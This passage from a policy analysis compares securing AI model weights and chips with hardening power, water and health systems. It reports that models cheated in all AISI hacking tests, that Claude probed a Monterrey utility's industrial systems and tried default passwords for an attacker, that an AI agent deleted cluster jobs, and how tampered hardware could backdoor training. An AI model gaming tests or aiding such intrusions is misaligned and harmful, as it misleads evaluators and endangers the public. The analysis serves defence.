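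Suppose a theft at month 2 has a probability of 30 per cent, hardening finishes at month 36, and the lag is 8 months, slightly longer than the latest estimate for hacking. The theft would lead to 34 months of risk instead of 28, so preventing it saves an expected 0.3 × 6*h* = 1.8*h*. Finishing the hardening at month 30 saves 6*h*, because it removes six months of risk whether or not anyone steals the model.

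If open models instead take 36 months to catch up, services will have finished hardening by then, so theft is the only danger. Stopping it saves 0.3 × 34 = 10.2*h*. Hardening six months sooner helps only in the 30 per cent of cases with a theft, so it saves 0.3 × 6 = 1.8*h*. Stopping theft now saves more than hardening sooner, which reverses the earlier ranking.

| Open-weight lag (*L*) | Stopping the theft saves | Hardening six months sooner saves |
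|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 1.35*h* | 6*h* |
| 8 months | 1.8*h* | 6*h* |
| 22 months | 6*h* | 6*h* |
| 36 months | 10.2*h* | 1.8*h* |

When open models arrive before the hardening is finished, *H* drops out of the formula and stopping the theft saves *p* × *h* × (*L* − *s*), so only the chance of theft and the thief's head start matter. With the other numbers unchanged, the two efforts are equally useful at a lag of 22 months, more than three times the latest measurement. At a lag of 8 months, even if theft were certain, stopping it would save 6*h*, which would only match the saving from hardening six months sooner.

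The thief's willingness to share matters as much as the chance of theft. If a state keeps the model to itself and does a tenth of the harm that general availability would, stopping the theft prevents 0.18*h* of harm instead of 1.8*h*. A leak of training methods can do nearly as much harm as a theft of weights that are then shared. If the leak cuts the lag from 8 months to 6, services face two more months of risk in the 70 per cent of cases where nobody steals the model, which adds 1.4*h* of harm.

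The lag also depends on policy. Chinese companies could stop publishing their best models, or governments could restrict open releases, and either would make weight security more valuable. There is little sign of this yet. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after its two-week delay, and the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly do not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Expecting open releases to continue favours hardening civilian infrastructure, but the case for starting with developers is much stronger if they are expected to stop.

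### What the toy model leaves out

The most important omission is cost, since the figures compare only benefits. At a lag of 8 months, stopping the theft would still be better value than speeding up the hardening if it cost less than 30 per cent as much.

In practice, thousands of operators won't all finish hardening on the same day, and extra money may speed up only some of them. If it brings hardening forward by six months for a tenth of services, measured by the harm they would suffer, it saves 0.6*h*, which is less than the 1.8*h* saved by stopping the theft. To save more than that, it has to reach more than 30 per cent of services. That is hard if engineers must visit each utility in turn, but more realistic if the money improves products that many utilities already use. It is just as idealised, though, to assume that a security programme would certainly stop the theft. If the programme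 halves the chance of theft, it saves only 0.9*h*, and hardening saves more if it reaches more than 15 per cent of services.

Thieves can also steal again as newer models gain dangerous abilities. Suppose a new dangerous ability appears every six months from month 0 to month 30. Each has the same lag and the same chance of theft two months after it appears, and each does harm *h* a month. Over 36 months, stopping every theft prevents about 10*h* of harm, while finishing the hardening six months sooner prevents about 30*h*. Repetition increases both figures because good hardening protects against all the abilities at once. Physical safeguards and recovery plans might protect that broadly, but software defences might not. If each new generation of models defeats them, repeated theft matters much more than the toy model implies.

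A thief could also use a stolen model for AI research. In the toy model, the thief's advantage ends once open models catch up with the stolen one, but by then a state with plenty of chips might have used its copy to build a better model. This is probably the best reason to think the toy model undervalues weight security, at least for a government worried about the balance of power.

Finally, the toy model assumes that anyone who has an AI model can run it on as many targets as they like. In reality, attackers need chips, which limits them whether the AI model is stolen or open, though perhaps not equally. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as the Mistral model that runs on a single eight-chip server. A stolen frontier model may well need more hardware than that, in which case a gang short of chips would gain less from the theft than the model's lead in ability suggests.

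## Whether chips and training clusters deserve the same priority as model weights

The main reason for ranking chips alongside model weights is that an attacker cannot run any model without chips. But securing compute can mean three things: keeping chips away from adversaries, making sure nobody has tampered with the hardware, or keeping data centres running during an attack. Success at one does little for the others. For example, making sure hardware is free of tampering doesn't prevent it from being smuggled to an adversary or keep a cluster running when its power fails.

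### How chip supply limits an attacker

Suppose a developer needs 10^26 calculations to train a model. An H200 chip from the American company Nvidia can do about 10^15 calculations a second for this kind of work, and a cluster might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. The developer would need about 29,000 H200s to finish in 100 days. A country that cannot gather that many has to train a smaller model or take longer.

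Running a very large model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3's compressed weights occupy about 1.4 terabytes. An H200 has 0.141 terabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten chips, and two eight-chip servers could hold them with some memory left for processing requests. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for production use. If a cluster of that size produced 20,000 tokens a second and each hacking agent needed 50 tokens a second, it could run 400 agents at once. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, the cluster would cost about $4,600 a day.

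A state that used 100,000 chips in the same way could run about 625,000 agents, and losing half its chips would reduce that by more than 300,000. A gang that needs only 64 chips can rent them under a false name, and no realistic export control would make chips too scarce for that. Denying access to chips therefore limits how much a state can do at once but hardly affects whether a small group can attack a hospital.

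Where denying access to chips works, it has two advantages over guarding weights. It limits the use of stolen, distilled and open models alike, so the spread of open-weight models does not defeat it. It also helps even when it only partly succeeds. A thief can copy a stolen model any number of times, but a smuggler has to move every chip, so stopping half the shipments roughly halves the gain.

Export controls on chips have side effects. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that they push China to develop its own chips. A country that cannot train a frontier model also has more reason to steal one, so tighter chip controls make weight security more important.

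### US chip controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, as much compute as one or two leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, counting cooling and the rest of the server, that would be 750,000 to a million chips.

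Trade statistics can partly check estimates of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. If the gap consisted entirely of smuggled chips, at an illustrative $40,000 each, it would amount to 80,000 chips by that route.

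Nvidia denied for years that its chips were being smuggled. On 3 December 2026 its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that he denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules. He also said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that the Justice Department is investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

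The hearing did not establish how many chips had been diverted, which McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers the most important question. McGuire's account of Megaspeed suggests why it is hard to answer. In late 2023 the United States extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and very little money, but it won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence, because on paper Megaspeed was Singaporean. Nvidia put it on a "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying it.

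Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad and use them remotely. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

A new rule aimed at such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the rule should stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying American-owned company. They also need one to send chips anywhere if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to Chinese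 companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s in one data centre or a group of linked data centres. That is far too few chips to train a frontier model quickly, but enough for eleven of the 64-chip clusters in the example above. The rule is therefore much better suited to slowing training than to preventing small hacking operations.

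The same rule abolished the export classification for model weights, which was part of a January 2025 regulation that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. American export law became stricter about chips but dropped its category for weights. This makes little difference to theft, which happens outside the licensing system.

Washington has also been approving legal sales, and catching smugglers achieves little if it licenses similar chips in larger numbers. Records released by a House committee list licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals...* (2026). That is nearly twice Tavenner's figure for two years of smuggling, although the records list the chips as approved, not shipped. In July a US official said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says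 Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter before stopping shipments, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

Congress may make the policy more consistent. McGuire expects it to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

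### Could chip controls protect essential services?

Chip controls could help a water utility by slowing the developers of open-weight models, many of whom are Chinese. Suppose Grunewald is right and enforcement halves China's AI compute. Because the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, Chinese developers would reach each level about eight months later. If the open-weight lag grew by the same amount, essential services would have eight more months to prepare, unless someone stole and shared the closed model.

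In the toy model of theft and hardening, with a 30 per cent chance of theft, the longer lag would save 0.7 × 8*h* = 5.6*h*, where *h* is the harm services suffer in a month of exposure. Preventing theft without lengthening the lag would save only 1.35*h*. If enforcement removed a quarter of China's compute instead of half, the delay would be about 3.3 months and the saving about 2.3*h*.

These savings are close to the most that controls could achieve. Controls mainly stop new shipments, and the chips already in China will work for years. Distillation and better post-training can also improve a model without much more compute. Even so, a modest delay to open models could help hospitals and utilities more than preventing one theft, because its benefit would not depend on whether a theft would otherwise have happened.

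### Tampered chips, servers and firmware

A server in an AI cluster contains AI chips, ordinary processors, network cards and a small management computer that lets staff restart the machine remotely. Each runs firmware, built-in software that starts before the operating system. Malicious firmware can evade security programs, which run on top of the operating system, and can remain even after all the server's other software is reinstalled.

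Suppose a spy plants malicious firmware in a supplier's network cards. The developer keeps its weights encrypted in storage, but the AI chips have to decrypt them before using them. If the chips exchange parts of the model unencrypted, a tampered card can copy the pieces passing through it and hide them in outgoing traffic. A bandwidth limit would slow the leak. Chips that encrypt everything leaving the processor would make the copied data useless, provided nobody had tampered with the chips themselves.

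The spy could also interfere with training. Planting a particular behaviour, such as obeying a secret command, would be extremely hard because a network card cannot identify which of a trillion numbers to alter. The spy would do better to use the card as a foothold for changing the training data or code. Making a model worse is easier, because small random errors look like ordinary hardware faults. Hendrycks and colleagues list covert damage to training runs as one way a state might sabotage a rival's AI project.

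A model with a hidden behaviour could harm everyone who uses it. ARI points out that only a handful of companies build the models that other sectors depend on, so a flaw in one can spread to everything built on it. This is also a multiplier, and the spread of open-weight models does not weaken it. If a utility's defensive software contains a backdoor, the fact that attackers could have downloaded a similar model does not make the utility any safer.

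Public evidence of hardware tampering is sparse. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed NSA staff intercepting shipments of network equipment and installing implants before sending the equipment on. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro, but Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and nobody has publicly confirmed the story. States can clearly tamper with hardware, but it is hard to say how often they do, or whether anyone has done it to a frontier training cluster.

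Developers can fix some firmware weaknesses within weeks by installing manufacturer-signed updates. Hardware takes much longer to replace, and nobody can fully inspect a chip's billions of transistors without destroying it. Designing a chip takes two or three years, and a data centre may keep its chips for five, so a protection that chip designers started on today might first ship in 2029 and reach most of a developer's machines in the early 2030s. There is therefore a case for starting work on SL5 hardware first.

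Some ways of preventing smuggling could make the hardware less secure. Tavenner discusses location verification, which lets regulators check where a chip is. One method sends the chip a signal and times the reply. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. This method adds little risk, but a feature that let the government switch off smuggled chips remotely would be much more dangerous, since an attacker who obtained the command could shut down American clusters.

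### Attacks that stop a cluster

Losing a training cluster delays a company, while losing a hospital or a water plant can kill people. Developers already expect interruptions because large clusters break down often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Training software regularly saves the model's state, so a run can resume from the last save after a failure. If an attack idled 29,000 chips for a month, the lost time would cost about $63 million at $3 per chip-hour. That would be a serious loss for the company, but its customers could still use the previous model.

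Destroying a cluster also gives the attacker no new ability to use elsewhere, so the multiplier argument does not apply. It may also postpone dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrence strategy that needs clusters to stay vulnerable, and they recommend building AI data centres far from cities, which would reduce the danger to civilians.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from fighting the fires. These were general cloud sites, so the businesses that rented them lost services. Most known incidents at frontier developers have involved unauthorised access, though in one exception an AI agent deleted jobs on an Anthropic cluster.

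A data centre can matter as much as a power station if public services have no substitute for it. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in South Korea shut down more than 600 public systems, some of them for weeks. The fire was an accident and most of the systems were not AI, but a government that ran its services on a few AI clusters would face the same danger.

American public bodies are moving in that direction. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications, and energy companies use it to predict which grid equipment needs maintenance. The US military has used AI tools for real-time targeting in Iran, and in 2026 the Pentagon gave its Maven targeting system the formal status it needs for use across the armed forces.

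Heavy use makes an AI outage dangerous only if users cannot safely wait for service to return. A drug reviewer without AI works more slowly, and a grid company can usually wait a day for a maintenance forecast, but a military unit in combat may not be able to wait an hour. A utility that relied on a frontier model to detect intrusions might not be able to wait either, because an attacker could disable the model's servers just before breaking in. The utility's safety would then depend partly on the availability of the cluster running the model.

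This would matter for the clusters that serve finished models, which may not be the same clusters that train new models. Fortifying them is only one remedy. The utility could also arrange a second AI supplier, keep a smaller open-weight model on its own machines and make sure staff can run the pumps by hand. These precautions would also help if the AI company went bankrupt or released a bad software update.

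### Clusters depend on the grid and the water supply

A large cluster uses hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city, and many data centres evaporate water to cool their chips. Batteries and generators can cover a short power cut, but running a whole training cluster on diesel for weeks would be very expensive. If cooling fails, the chips have to shut down within minutes. An attacker who cannot get into a well-guarded data centre may find it much easier to attack the local substation or water company.

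A funder who secured everything on the developer's site before turning to utilities would leave the cluster exposed. Securing utilities first has a similar flaw, because data centres can endanger the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. This left the grid with 1,500 megawatts too much supply, and its operators had to reduce generation quickly to control the voltage. An attacker who could trigger the same switch through the data centres' control systems could threaten the electricity supply of nearby homes and hospitals.

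Some improvements therefore serve both groups, such as better protection for a substation that feeds a hospital and a cluster, or a rule that data centres must disconnect gradually. Policy proposals also often combine AI security with civilian protection. The 23 recommendations in a 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) include tighter chip controls, security guidelines for model weights, more electricity for AI and investment in cyber resilience, without ranking one aim above the other.

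### Which parts of compute the multiplier argument supports

Hardware integrity is the strongest candidate for the same priority as model weights, at least on the machines that hold unreleased models. A tampered server could defeat the other protections around the weights, and a corrupted model could reach thousands of users. The work should start with those machines, because checking every server that runs a public chatbot would cost far more and would protect models that attackers can already query.

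Chip denial deserves high priority from a government that fears mass operations by a rival state. It deserves less from a funder concerned mainly with criminal gangs, who need few chips, though slowing the release of capable open-weight models would help against them too. Most of the work falls to export officials, customs officers and chip sellers, so a philanthropic fund could probably contribute more by paying for research on smuggling and location checks than by trying to secure the supply chain itself.

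The multiplier argument barely supports protecting training clusters from outages. Owners lose money when their clusters stop, so they have good reason to pay for generators, guards and spare capacity themselves. Public money would be better spent on the shared substations and water systems, and on fallbacks for any hospital, utility or military unit that can no longer work without AI.

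## How much harm attacks on power, water and health systems can do

Known cyberattacks on electricity and water systems have caused disruptions lasting hours or days, and no confirmed deaths. Attacks on hospitals and their suppliers have done more damage and have almost certainly killed people. None has caused a national catastrophe, which weakens the claim that essential services are already exposed to one. But attackers may be able to do more harm than this record suggests, because some have held back and some of their tools are only months old.

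The figures in the table come mostly from the governments, hospitals and companies involved.

| Attack | Effect | Duration | Known deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian electricity distributors, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours | None | – |
| Substation near Kyiv, December 2016 | Loss of about a fifth of the city's power | About an hour | None | – |
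| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | At least 30 wind and solar farms and two heat-and-power plants attacked; customers kept their power and heat | Brief outage at one plant | None | – |
| US water systems, summer 2026 | Pressure changes and precautionary boil-water notices in some towns | – | None | – |
| WannaCry in England's National Health Service (NHS), May 2017 | About 19,000 cancelled appointments | About a week | None established | £92 million |
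| Change Healthcare, United States, February 2024 | Disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies; stolen data on 192.7 million people | Weeks to months | No reliable count | $3.1 billion in 2024 |
| Synnovis, London, June 2024 | 10,152 postponed outpatient appointments and 1,710 postponed procedures | Months | One, with other contributing causes | £32.7 million |

### Electricity

In the 2015 Ukrainian attack, hackers got into the distributors' office networks through infected email attachments and spent months learning how the companies worked. They then took over the operators' screens and opened breakers at about 30 substations. They also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so engineers had to drive out and close the breakers by hand.

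A year later, malware opened the breakers near Kyiv automatically, causing an hour's blackout. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, concluded in 2019 that the attackers had intended much greater harm. They also tried to disable the relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents, but failed because of a programming error in their malware. They apparently wanted engineers hurrying to restore power to damage the substation themselves. Russia's missiles and drones have since caused far longer blackouts in Ukraine than its hackers did.

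The attackers in Poland were also trying to destroy things. They struck on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, found that every wind and solar site attacked had a remote-access device exposed to the internet that did not require a second login step. Once inside, the attackers used default passwords to reach the controllers. They loaded corrupted firmware onto some, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. The grid company could no longer see or control the sites, but they kept generating electricity. Even if all 30 had stopped, the Polish grid would have remained stable.

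At a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, the attackers had stolen credentials months earlier and tried to wipe the company's computers, but security software blocked them. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes their more successful attack on a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. They shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, but the operators responded quickly enough to keep the heat on. The attackers had entered through a private mobile network whose settings let any connected device communicate with any other, a mistake that surveys found was common in Poland.

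CERT Polska blames the attack on a group linked to Russia's FSB security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos point to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). Hackers have also targeted power plants elsewhere in Europe. Sweden's civil defence minister said in April 2026 that pro-Russian hackers had tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant the year before, the SANS Institute reports. In August, the *Telegraph* reported that Iran-backed hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days, which did not affect the country's wider supply.

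### Water

*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the summer 2026 attacks on American water systems changed the pressure in some towns' supplies. A drop in pressure can let contaminated water into the pipes, which is why officials told people to boil their water. In December 2023, Irish newspapers reported that an attack on a rural water scheme in County Mayo had left about 180 households without water for two days.

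The best-known reported attempt to poison a water supply may have been an accident. In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had raised the setting for lye, a caustic chemical used in water treatment, to more than 100 times its normal level. An operator saw the change and reversed it. The FBI later said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion, and a former city manager has attributed the change to an employee's mistake.

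Poisoning a town through its water plant's control system takes more than changing the chemical dose setting. The dosing pump has a maximum output, the plant has to have enough of the chemical in stock, and staff or separate sensors may notice the change before the water reaches anyone. An attacker would also have to keep falsifying the readings. But a failure that goes unnoticed can do great harm. In 1993, a parasite got through one of Milwaukee's treatment plants, made an estimated 403,000 people ill and contributed to more than 50 deaths. No known cyberattack on a water system has done harm on anything close to that scale.

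### Health care

In June 2024, criminals encrypted the computers of Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for several large London hospitals. The hospitals stayed open but could not get most blood tests done at normal speed. Doctors had trouble matching blood to patients, so the NHS appealed for donors with type O blood, which is safe for most people. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in a patient's death.

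Attackers broke into Change Healthcare, which processes claims and payments for much of the American health system, by using a stolen password on a remote-access portal that had no second login step. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74 per cent reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. One company's weakness affected thousands of providers, so essential services are not all separate targets, and some of the most useful hardening may be at a few shared suppliers.

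Deaths from attacks on hospitals are hard to count because nobody knows which patients would have survived otherwise. Hannah Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota compared American hospitals before and during ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock computers and demand payment. Among Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about three in 100 to about four. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so the total among all patients was probably higher.

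WannaCry also matters because a theft made it possible. It was a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself, and it relied on a hacking tool the NSA had developed. An unknown group stole the tool and published it in April 2017. A month later, attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used it to infect more than 200,000 computers around the world, including many in English hospitals.

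This is the closest historical parallel to the multiplier argument, because one theft from a well-guarded organisation helped attackers harm hospitals that the thieves may never have considered. But Microsoft had released a fix two months before the outbreak, and hospitals that had installed it were protected against the worm's main way of spreading. Either better security at the NSA or faster patching at the hospitals could have prevented most of the damage. Patching would also have helped against anyone who found the same flaw independently.

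### What a catastrophe would look like

There is no agreed threshold for a catastrophe, but 1,000 deaths is a reasonable one for this comparison. Accidents and natural disasters suggest that a power cut's length matters much more than the number of people it affects. In August 2003, a blackout in the United States and Canada cut power to about 50 million people, most for less than two days. A later study estimated about 90 excess deaths in New York City. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, more than 4.5 million homes lost power, some for several days in freezing weather. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm.

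After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, some residents had no power for nearly a year. A study commissioned by the island's government estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months. The storm also wrecked roads, homes and hospitals, so the blackout did not cause all of those deaths. Still, a cyberattack would probably have to cut off electricity for weeks to kill thousands of people, and the longest blackout in the table lasted six hours.

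*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes an attack that could do this. In the scenario, hackers study the American electricity industry for months, then install malware in the control rooms of power plants in the north-east. The malware stays hidden until they trigger it, then destroys the 50 generators it can control, which cuts off power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. Some areas get power back within a day, but others wait weeks. The estimated loss to the American economy is $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

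The physical damage in the Lloyd's scenario is plausible. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by sending digital commands that disconnected it from the grid and reconnected it out of sync. But the scenario was a stress test of whether insurers could pay claims after an extreme event. Lloyd's called the attack improbable but technologically possible, and did not estimate deaths. A security improvement that saved even some of the generators would shorten the blackout.

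The attackers have to get into dozens of plants, find a destructive command that works on each kind of equipment, avoid discovery until the last moment and get past any mechanical protection. The damaged parts must also be hard to replace, which is the easiest condition to meet, at least for transformers. In 2024 an advisory council to the US president put the wait for large transformers at 80 to 210 weeks.

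Staying hidden may be the hardest condition, because one discovery could put every plant on alert. Suppose staff at each of 50 plants have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing the intruder in time, and one warning would stop the whole operation. The attackers' chance of reaching the final stage is then 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. If a better tool cut the chance of being noticed at each plant to 1 per cent, the attackers' chance would rise to about 61 per cent. Real warnings do not always spread that well, but a tool that made little difference at any one plant could matter a lot in an attack on many.

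### What has limited the harm

Manual operation limited the harm in Ukraine in 2015, as did quick work by operators at the smaller Polish plant. An AI model cannot prevent engineers from operating equipment by hand, but it could help attackers hit more sites than engineers can reach. If a power company has ten crews that can each restore four substations a day, 30 substations take them less than a day, while 600 take 15 days. Many organisations would struggle well before that. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security...* (2026).

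Varied equipment protects plants less than it seems to. Plants use different controllers, so an attack that works at one may fail at the next. But the attackers in Poland damaged several makers' devices on the same day, because so many still had default passwords. Where an operator's computer had a different administrator password, the attackers failed to guess it and the computer survived. The attack was also partly scripted, and if it failed on one device in a section of a network, it didn't continue to the rest. An AI agent could have worked out what went wrong and tried something else.

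Not knowing which pump, valve or relay to tamper with, and when, has been a more serious obstacle for attackers. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats this specialist knowledge as the main limit on industrial attacks. It also reports a warning from the security company Kaspersky that industrial firms are giving public AI models their engineering problems, and that attackers will eventually be able to use the knowledge that builds up there. Capable AI seems more likely to weaken this limit than any of the others.

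States have also chosen not to do as much damage as they could. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years without disrupting them, and that the hackers were probably preparing for a future conflict. Fear of retaliation presumably explains much of this restraint, and AI does not remove that fear. Criminals usually want to be paid, so they have little reason to destroy equipment that a victim would pay to recover. The danger is that AI may give similar abilities to people with less to lose, such as terrorists. The harm so far is therefore probably less than states could do, and is a poor guide to what a terrorist group with good tools would do.

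### AI in tests on simulated plants

AISI's simulations include "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network, and "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Mussington's figure of 1.3 steps out of seven is for earlier models on what appears to be the same test.

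Both networks are easier to attack than a real utility's. The model starts with a foothold inside, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI says its results do not show how these abilities would work against defended systems. AISI also found in July that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability, which makes any single success harder to interpret.

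The security company Frenos instead tested whether models could plan an attack. It gave ten models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models managed only 18 to 32 per cent. Frenos did not name the models, and it sells protection against such attacks. Producing a plan also falls far short of carrying out an attack, though Frenos said better software around the models could have improved their scores.

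| Test | Best closed models | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | 3 of 10 attempts | No published completion |
| Frenos' industrial attack plans | About 90% of attempts | 36.2% of attempts |

The open-weight result on the company network comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It predates GLM-5.3, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is probably smaller now. Out of 100 networks as weak as the simulated one, an attacker with Kimi K3 might expect to gain control of 10, and an attacker with a leading closed model might expect to gain control of 60 or 70.

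The gap in planning matters less than it looks, because an attacker can make as many plans as they like before touching the target. If each attempt by the open-weight model has an independent 36.2 per cent chance of success, five attempts give an 89 per cent chance of at least one good plan. The attacker would still have to recognise the good plan, which takes some of the expertise the model was supposed to supply. They also get fewer retries when carrying out the attack, because failed commands can set off alarms or accidentally stop the equipment.

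Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about. The review found less evidence of a leap in discovering flaws. Organisations using Mythos reported many more serious flaws than before, but they had also begun spending much more on looking for them. In curl, software which has been heavily checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

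Epoch AI concluded that wide access to such a model would force organisations to patch much faster. This matters a great deal to a hospital, whose office computers run common, frequently updated software. It matters less to a water company whose controller is on the open internet with a default password, because a hacker can log in without an exploit.

*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use. Anthropic describes a defensive project in which researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, in far less time than an expert would have needed. That speed can help attackers as well as defenders who want to test more plants.

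### AI in real attacks on utilities

The best-documented case is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs it from more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. After getting into the utility's office network, the attacker asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office computers to the industrial systems and identified it as important, although the attacker had shown no interest in such systems.

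The server's login page required only a password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and others specific to the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems, and saw no new industrial hacking technique. It thinks AI mainly saved the attacker time and made industrial systems more visible to someone who would not have known to look for them. A strong password was enough to stop this attempt, but Dragos expects defences that rely only on keeping intruders out to become less effective as models improve.

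In August 2026 the NSA, CISA, FBI, Department of Energy and Environmental Protection Agency warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. The scripts are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, and the hackers look for controllers that are exposed to the internet and run outdated software. The agencies called this "an active threat", according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, reports in its *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) that hackers are also targeting other makers' controllers.

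This comes closer than the Monterrey case to an AI-assisted attack that reached control systems. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program. But according to a summary by George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, the activity was mainly scouting and testing, with no confirmed destructive attack. Sabin reports that the targeted type of device also played a key part in the summer's attacks on water systems. That makes a connection likely but does not prove that AI-written code changed the water pressure in any town.

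Other hackers do not use such scripts. Help Net Security reports that a group American agencies believe is linked to Iran has been accessing controllers at water, energy and government sites since at least March 2026. The group uses the manufacturer's own configuration software to connect to controllers that are reachable from the internet. It has copied project files and falsified the data on operators' screens.

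### How much of the danger depends on a frontier model

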